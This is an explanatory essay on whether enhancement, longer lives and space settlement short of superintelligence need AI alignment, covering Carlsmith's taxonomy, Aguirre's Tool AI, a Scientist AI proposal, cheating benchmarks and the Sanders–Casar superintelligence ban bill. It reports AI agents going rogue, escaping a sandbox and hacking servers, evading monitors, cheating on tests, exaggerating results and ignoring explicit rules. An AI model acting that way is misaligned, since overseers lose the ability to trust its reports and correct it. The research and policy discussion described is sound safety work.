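# Human futures short of superintelligence: enhancement, longer lives and space settlement, and whether they need AI alignment

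## What counts as short of superintelligence, and what it means to depend on alignment

People have long wanted sharper minds, longer lives and homes beyond Earth, and many now expect artificial intelligence to bring these closer. Some imagine this happening without anyone building a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. In these futures, AI does much of the research and some of the labour, and people end up healthier, cleverer or living on Mars. The reason for stopping short of superintelligence is safety, since nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably try to do what its makers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Researchers call this the problem of alignment. Whether a future without superintelligence can leave this problem unsolved depends on details that differ a good deal from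 one hoped-for future to the next.

Human enhancement is the use of genetic, medical or electronic methods to raise a person's abilities above the normal range. Parents might select or edit embryos for intelligence, or an adult might get an implant that connects the brain to a computer. The most radical form is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that brain would.

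Limited life extension lets people live years or a few decades longer, but they still age and die of ageing. One example would be a treatment that restored some youthful function to old cells. Abolishing ageing goes beyond this, and some people who want to abolish it expect that to require a superintelligence.

Space settlement ranges from an outpost that depends on cargo from Earth to a self-sufficient settlement that would survive if those shipments stopped for good. Some plans would also send self-replicating machines to other stars.

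The hope of achieving enhancement, longer lives and space settlement without AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) appears mostly in essays and on online forums about AI risk. Contributors there have listed technologies, including life extension, genetic engineering and space travel, to show that the coming decades could go well without AGI. Others reply that an ageing and shrinking population will produce too few of the new ideas such projects need, and that only AGI can supply the rest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues instead for seeking the benefits from limited AI tools.

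### The terms

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a superintelligence as a system that is far better than any expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible. This excludes tasks like noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. A superintelligence need not be as powerful as physics allows, and one that only just meets the definition is a "minimal superintelligence". Companies and countries don't meet it, though they outperform individuals at many tasks. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, if Microsoft had played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best player would have alone.

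AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence and a much vaguer one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that the term now mixes two separate things, how general a system is and how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. AI companies and researchers have also added rival definitions, so what a claim about AGI means depends on whose definition it uses. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists four that conflict. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive skills, and Anthropic's on the acceleration of research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term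 "powerful AI".

CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* gives the everyday sense of "agent": an AI system that works through several steps of a task without fresh input at each one. It may browse the web, send email or run other programs. The worry about superintelligence concerns a stronger kind of agent. Carlsmith has in mind systems that use a sophisticated model of the world to make and carry out coherent plans, at least partly to achieve fairly long-term results.

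Such an agent has "gone rogue", in Carlsmith's usage, when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being switched off, lie about its motives, escape from the computers meant to hold it, or gather money and hardware without permission. Power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different aims could have reasons to do this. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. This could happen even if many AIs went rogue separately and kept fighting and trading with one another.

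The definition excludes cases where people voluntarily hand power to AIs or deliberately use AIs to take power from other people, though both may sound like loss of control. In Carlsmith's example, a dictator's AI general invades a neighbouring country. The AI is not rogue if the dictator wanted the invasion, but it is if it refuses to give the army back afterwards. A future can therefore go badly wrong without any failure of alignment, so an AI's obedience is not enough to make a plan safe.

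### Where the line falls at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that few people expected the proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted one might arrive in 2050. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one result that people had named in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, well on the way to weapons grade.

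Understanding AI presents another reading alongside his, in which the kind of intelligence that proves such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Some evidence for the second reading came four days after the proof. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong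 answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam collects known weak spots and is not a fair sample of easy tasks. Much of the drop is also arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. In every family, the top five models succeeded at least once, so they have the ability but don't use it reliably.

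Models do worse on other tests of vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found accuracy on counting between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. In *TuringSpace* (2026), where models must manipulate objects on a screen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but they misread the scene, especially its depth, and even the results of their own moves.

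Longer pieces of work show the same unevenness, though it is harder to pin down. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He asked it for an original research paper and got one with a clever design, better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results. It didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results were in.

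How much a model can do depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. According to Huxiu, the length of task that GPT-6 can manage alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Test results also depend on the set-up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had both said that month that AGI was here, but neither offered a definition or a test.

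By Carlsmith's standard there is no superintelligence yet, since a system that miscounts coffee mugs is not far better than people at basically everything. Because the standard covers all of a system's abilities, a model could fall short of it for years by miscounting mugs while becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, persuading people or designing other AIs, which are the skills that would matter if it went rogue. Carlsmith thinks systems short of full superintelligence will probably be strongly superhuman in some key domains and will raise some of the same difficulties early.

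### Avoiding, handling and solving

Carlsmith's taxonomy starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control. Benefits means getting access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases, ending poverty and speeding up science. People who could use the available thinking power to cure cancer but choose not to have still achieved Benefits, because the goal requires only access. Since it covers only the "main" benefits, a slower or more expensive route also counts if it gets people roughly as far.

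Pursuing Benefits can mean losing Safety. Anyone who loses Safety has failed on the alignment problem, whatever else they gained. People can keep Safety in different ways, depending on whether they build superintelligent agents and what they can then do with them.

| Outcome | Loss of control? | Superintelligent agents built? | Their main abilities safe to draw on? | Main benefits within reach? |
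|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Yes | Usually | No | No longer the point |
| Avoiding | No | No | Does not arise | Possibly |
| Handling | No | Yes | No, restricted uses only | Possibly |
| Solving | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Handling the alignment problem might mean using a superintelligent agent only for mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment. Solving it requires what Carlsmith calls elicitation, which means getting the AI to perform as well as it would if it were trying its best to do the task the way people want. He leaves open how to achieve this. Good motives in the AI would help, and so would limits on what it can do.

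Safety without Benefits is "costly non-failure". Safety with Benefits is "victory". Solving always brings victory, while avoiding and handling can end either way, because superintelligent agents are not the only source of the benefits. Carlsmith lists several others:

- AI that is not an agent, or an agent whose abilities are narrow or uneven
- agents that run very fast but are only somewhat better than humans
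- agents that care only about short-term results, or about following rules
- enhanced human thinking, through biological changes, brain-computer interfaces or brain emulations

Carlsmith even includes animals with enhanced minds among the possible substitutes for superintelligence. How much we would lose by relying on such substitutes depends on what limits progress. If curing cancer is slow mainly because experiments take a long time to run, a superintelligence might not find a cure much sooner than a large number of fast, slightly-better-than-human AIs. The same reasoning should apply even more strongly to ageing, where the decisive experiment takes decades. But Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence might find ways to learn more from less data.

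Enhancement, longer lives and space settlement all count as avoidance if they happen without superintelligent agents. Whether they amount to victory is a matter of degree. Ten more years of healthy life would be a large benefit but only a small part of what people hope for from superintelligence, and Carlsmith grants that getting some of the benefits is very different from getting none. Because he asks whether anyone has built superintelligent *agents*, a superintelligent system that only answered questions would still count as avoidance for him, even though it would not be "short of superintelligence".

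Carlsmith acknowledges that avoiding the problem, as humanity does today, does not remove the threat. If somebody eventually builds superintelligent agents, people will have to handle the problem, solve it or fail. Time spent avoiding is valuable if people use it to prepare. But avoidance delays cures, and it also gives up the help a safe superintelligence could offer with making the next systems safe and restraining reckless developers. Carlsmith calls these "transition benefits" and cares about them more than any others. Those who avoid superintelligence have to find that help elsewhere, perhaps from weaker AIs or enhanced people.

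Solving the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense would not guarantee safety. One company could solve it after a rival's AI had already gone rogue, or could find its methods too slow and costly to use in a race with competitors. He sets aside stricter standards that would rule out these outcomes, such as safety that lasts forever or that holds up against the most careless competitor.

### Three questions for every case

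The taxonomy sorts outcomes, but judging whether a particular hoped-for future depends on alignment requires examining the AI that brings it about, the world around that AI, and the beings who live in the result.

1. Must the working AI, the system that does the research or labour, be aligned, and how reliably?
2. What prevents anyone from building superintelligence, and does that restraint hold if alignment is unsolved?
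3. Must the resulting people, copies or machines share our values?

How aligned the working AI needs to be depends mostly on how well people can check its output. The extreme case is the Riemann proof, which came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The communities that maintain Lean certified it within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, and worked from an inert copy in case the original files held malicious code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. People could still rely on the theorem without understanding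 the proof or knowing anything about Claude's motives.

Medicine and engineering have no such checker and rely on experiments, which are slow and can mislead. Carlsmith, summarising his later essays, is most hopeful about handing AI the kinds of research that people can judge by experiment or formal proof. He also thinks that limiting an AI's options works best on systems that are not yet superintelligent, and that by the time people build full superintelligences they will probably also need a mature science of shaping AI motives. The best argument for stopping short of superintelligence is that checks and restrictions can then provide some of the safety that would otherwise have to come from alignment.

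Something has to keep AI below superintelligence, whether law, treaty, a shortage of hardware or fear. Unsolved alignment gives cautious people their strongest reason to hold back, but it also means that one incautious builder, who may sincerely believe the problem is solved, is enough to ruin the plan. Carlsmith calls a society's ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint", and he sees no clear path to adequate mechanisms or political will for a halt.

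Sharing people's values is different from obeying them. Carlsmith sets out a demanding standard, complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. He doubts that anyone needs this to get the main benefits, provided people can still correct the AI or shut it down. Shared values therefore matter most where later correction will be impossible. He only partly addresses whether enhanced people and emulations would share human values. He counts emulations as human because they inherit human motives by default, and he adds that the standard of trust people apply to a human would change as that human's abilities grew.

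AlphaFold2, the DeepMind model behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, predicted the structure of almost all of the 200 million known proteins, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025). It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its shape. It doesn't make plans or order supplies, and a chemist who doubts a predicted shape can test it. Users need it to be accurate, but alignment, in the sense of what a system is *trying* to do, hardly applies to it.

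An agent that runs a laboratory might be told to find a compound that slows the ageing of human cells. It would choose the experiments, buy the materials, direct the robots, read the results and decide what to do next. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and no one catches the errors, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. Better accuracy would fix that, but it would not stop an agent from skipping a safeguard it was told to use, as Mollick's did with the preregistration, or from going outside its limits to reach its goal. CBS News mentions OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A laboratory agent therefore needs to be aligned, or restricted and watched closely enough that its motives matter less.

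The two systems also differ in how hard they make it to stay short of superintelligence. A structure predictor can improve and still only predict structures. An agent that can plan experiments, write code and learn from results has many of the abilities needed to do AI research, so a company that builds one for biology has moved closer to automating the work that leads to superintelligence.

The choice between them makes no difference to the question of values, which depends on what they help to produce. If either helps to produce a drug that gives a patient ten more years, the patient is still the same person with the same values. But if it helps to produce an edited embryo or a running copy of someone's brain, there will be a new mind, and even a perfectly obedient laboratory agent does not determine what that mind will want.

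## Tool AI: seeking the benefits from limited systems

Some people want governments to favour systems like the structure predictor and to forbid the most capable versions of the laboratory agent. The fullest case for this is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He calls the systems he would keep "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control because its makers limit its autonomy, generality or capability.

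### The forbidden combination

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence, or capability (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He counts a system as full AGI only if it has all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. This standard is stricter than matching people across most cognitive work, so he would permit some systems that other people already call AGI.

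Many existing systems have only one of the three properties. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre gives as examples a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them under careful management. He would forbid only systems with all three, and superintelligence beyond them.

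The reasoning is that a system missing any one of the three properties leaves people some way to stay in charge. AlphaGo plays Go far better than any human but can't do anything else. A chatbot that only answers questions may know a great deal, but somebody still has to decide whether to act on its answers. An agent less capable than its supervisors can act alone, but they have a fair chance of noticing when it goes wrong. A system with all three properties has none of these limits. The Future of Life Institute adds that the same combination would let machines replace people, in their jobs or as a species. Aguirre compares AGI to a pet tiger and tools to a chainsaw, and he doesn't claim that tools are safe.

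He admits in a footnote that the boundary is hard to maintain. Greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others. For example, it may be easy to make a very general and capable system autonomous. As remedies, he suggests training "myopic" systems that plan badly or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

Research needs breadth as well as skill, and Aguirre proposes to get both by combining limited parts. In a drug search, for instance, one model might summarise the literature and another predict protein shapes, while ordinary software kept the records and a chemist chose what to make. Some parts could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole would be general and capable, and people could follow what passed between the parts. Aguirre would give up the efficiency that AI systems could probably gain by communicating in a code nobody understands.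 He also accepts that such a system may take more engineering than a single huge network. He thinks legal limits on computation would help here by making the huge network less of an option.

### Control with a number attached

Aguirre holds that meaningful control requires people to make the important decisions themselves and any autonomy the system has to come with a guarantee. He défines a guarantee as a stated probability of some failure, with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the average time between failures.

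The best possible reason is a mathematical proof. Programmers would write software to have a property, such as always letting a human shut it down, and then prove that it does. At the time of writing, this worked for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hoped that AI would extend it to "wrappers", the software that controls what goes in and out of an AI system, and eventually to AI systems themselves.

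The Riemann proof suggests that the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. Stating the right property to prove is harder. Engineers can write "an operator can shut this program down" in a form that a computer can check, because it is a claim about software and hardware. Nobody can do the same for "this compound will not harm patients", because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. Formal proof could therefore secure a laboratory agent's off-switch, but it would not show whether the agent's results are right.

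To stop people from building the forbidden combination, Aguirre wants governments to track the computation used to train and run large models, and to cap both. Few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks regulators could enforce the caps through the supply chain. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken care, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. The most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone could build or release them. Aguirre and his allies have kept to this approach in a follow-up called "A Better Path", whose liability rules are meant to make controllable tools a better business than autonomous agents. Donline (2026), which signed a related declaration, reposted the announcement of the follow-up.

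### What Aguirre concedes

Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future* that we would lose surprisingly little by giving up AGI. Narrow systems are already superhuman at their own tasks and need little computation. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so a cap on computation designed to prevent superintelligence wouldn't affect it. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and he would rather give them better tools than replace them. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could sustain 20 or 30 years of strong growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

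But he grants that "immortality" and a cure for every disease would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback. He answers that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the results, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime of something that faster progress in AI might have cured. They are mostly the old and the sick, who would gain the most from even a limited extension of life.

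He is also unsure that people can manage the tools. Criminals could use them to design weapons, companies could use them to manipulate customers, and many workers would lose their jobs even without AGI. He concludes that people can probably manage the tools if they have the will and coordinate, at least while the tools stay comparable to the best systems of early 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than those, so his cautious optimism doesn't automatically extend to them.

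He had also described the models of the day as a "sweet spot", clever enough to understand what people want but not for elaborate deception. That description looks less secure now. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, explains that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors, a worry he says was mainly theoretical until recently.

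### A scenario for 2035

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technologies, published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that run to 2035. One concerns decentralised and defensive technology. In the other, the Tool AI scenario, people build advanced and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Thirteen people contributed interviews or comments, including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording. The institute describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

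The scenario depends on developers choosing to scale up tools instead of agents, and on new ways to share the proceeds. When the Foresight Institute announced the project, readers quoted passages describing national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Poverty is still a problem in the scenario. The institute turned the scenario's main milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that stay open until 2030, so people can judge well before 2035 whether the world is on course for this scenario.

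How long the restraint should last is less clear. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. One reader found this surprising because only one of 39 respondents to his survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared. This would be a temporary form of what Carlsmith calls avoidance.

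### Can people control AI without solving alignment?

Aguirre's composite systems draw heavily on the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent. Drexler started from the observation that AI development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, designing a network and testing the result, and that AI can take over each of them separately. Progress could then become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. The products would be services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, with a fixed amount of time and resources. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, and it would include services for creating new services.

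The collection of services need not have a goal of its own, so nobody would have to align it as a single mind. People would still need each service to do its job, and Drexler suggested using independently developed systems to check one another. He claimed that people could get the benefits without powerful agents. He didn't claim that such agents were impossible, and somebody could still assemble one from the services.

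The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose removing agency altogether. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two components. One generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighing what each theory implies:

P(answer given the data) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

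Suppose one theory is 70% likely to be true and gives a drug a 90% chance of working, while a rival theory is 30% likely and gives it a 20% chance. The system should report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. It doesn't try to get the drug approved or make its forecast come true. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

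Such a system would lack an agent's reasons for seeking power. But its users would still need it to give its honest best estimates, even when they cannot check them. That is a good part of alignment, though it may be easier to achieve in a system with no plans.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and regulators already restrict what machines may do where lives are at stake. They also separate capability from power, because even a very capable system can only do what its owners give it access to do. Engineers have long limited access, audited decisions and built in automatic cut-outs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods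 will work for AI. They don't expect much from making the model itself safe. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defence in the email system.

All three arguments rely on checking what an AI does instead of trusting its motives. This works for a structure predictor, and for a composite system as long as people read what passes between its parts. It becomes doubtful when reading everything takes longer than doing the work, because people will start to approve things unread. The claim that tools don't require alignment to be solved is therefore true only while checking the output is practical and people actually do it.

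### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would undermine any such arrangement. Agents would be more profitable than tools, because a person has to act on a tool's recommendations, and people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. A firm that lets its system act directly would therefore beat one that doesn't, as happened in high-speed share trading. Agents would also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem would learn faster than one that takes whatever data people give it.

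*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) illustrates the economic point with driverless taxis. A passenger who had to specify every turn might as well drive, and there is no time to consult anyone when the car is about to crash. Aguirre notes that driving, though nominally a narrow task, takes broad knowledge of the world to do reliably. The example therefore shows how demand for one of his three properties can lead to systems that have the others too.

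*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could sell an extremely capable system that never acts without approval. Gwern would presumably reply that its competitors will sell one that acts without approval.

The pressure varies by field, though. In research on ageing, a study in mice can take years, so a scientist who spends a day reviewing the plan hardly delays anything. In AI research, many experiments finish within hours, so waiting for a person delays the work much more. Competition therefore pushes people out of AI research first, and that is the research that leads to superintelligence. A rule that kept medical AI at the level of a tool would barely slow medicine, but it wouldn't reduce the main danger.

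Use inside the AI companies fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research. This is a problem for Aguirre's caps, because if better methods get more out of each unit of computation, a cap that was safe when legislators wrote it will gradually become too loose.

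### Losing influence without losing control

Suppose the caps hold and every system obeys its owner. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could still lose most of their influence. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them.

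No AI has to seek power for this to happen. A company that replaces its staff with AI outcompetes one that doesn't, and can spend some of the profit on lobbying. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less to fear from its voters. Each change makes the next one harder to resist. Alignment in the usual sense doesn't help, because every system is doing what its owner wants. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI that replaces labour would weaken the incentive of the powerful to care about everyone else, and could leave a static society with a permanent ruling class.

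Tool AI would only partly protect workers. Aguirre cites modelling by Korinek and his collaborators in which wages rise as machines take over more of the tasks in each job, then collapse once machines can do nearly everything. Stopping at tools would keep wages rising for longer. But narrow tools could in principle cover most jobs between them, so limiting autonomy and generality doesn't guarantee that people's work will still be needed. The dividend funds in the Foresight scenario would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on continued payments from governments that no longer needed their work.

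The argument is hard to test because it concerns decades of institutional change that nobody has yet observed in full. The slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would also give voters time to respond. The argument still matters for anyone who hopes for longer lives or new abilities without superintelligence, because an obedient AI may discover a treatment, but whether ordinary people get it depends on how much influence they still have.

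### How often present agents cheat

Agents already do some research, so people can measure how far to trust them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in which an agent could score well without doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

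The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench also tracks how often models take shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked at cyber-security exercises with explicit rules, where another model read each run and flagged any action that broke them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

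| Measurement | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| UK AISI's cyber-security exercises | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |

The numbers depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% on CheatBench. UK AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. Aguirre asks for numbers of this kind, but there is not yet a good reason to expect the same rate in a laboratory.

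Even the lowest cheating rate is high for long projects. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants the rate very close to zero because agents meet chances to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". If an agent had 100 such chances per project and an independent 0.8% probability of cheating at each one, it would cheat at least once in about 55% of projects. At 4.1%, it would do so in over 98%. In a laboratory, cheating might mean inventing a measurement or leaving out a control experiment. A later trial would probably expose a useless drug, but only after years had passed and patients had taken it.

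Keeping AI below superintelligence doesn't stop it from cheating. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they said this was wrong less than half the time. But training can apparently reduce cheating a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's results. A less capable model from a careless developer may therefore be a worse research assistant than a more capable one from a careful developer.

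Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a system is. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Aguirre's line depends on being able to tell how capable a system is, and a statutory ban would too.

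### Can agents do the research themselves?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new method for training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper on this method to find an improvement of their own that worked as well. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

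Epoch could see the exaggeration because it had the human result to compare with. A laboratory looking for something new has no known result to check against, so a scientist who read only the agent's summary could easily follow a false lead. People would need to check the data and repeat the important experiments, or have a separate system do so. The test covers a single invention and can't show how agents would do in biology.

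A second experiment had a similar outcome. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original researchers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they kept pursuing unpromising approaches. When automated reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. More intelligence might fix the poor choice of experiments, but ignoring the rules is closer to an alignment failure, and it would matter more if the rules concerned dangerous materials.

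Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. For now, this favours Aguirre's picture of scientists with powerful tools, because the scientists still supply the judgement.

It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is far off. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Agents can speed up AI research by doing the parts they are good at, long before they can invent a training method or write a paper that reviewers would accept.

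## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: holding AI below a legal line

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence in the US and pause work on the most advanced AI below it. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September.

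The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar may first try a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), he said in November that such a "skinny bill" should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

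### What the bill would forbid

The permanent ban covers superintelligence itself and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. A system with even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including inside the company that made it. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

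- the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

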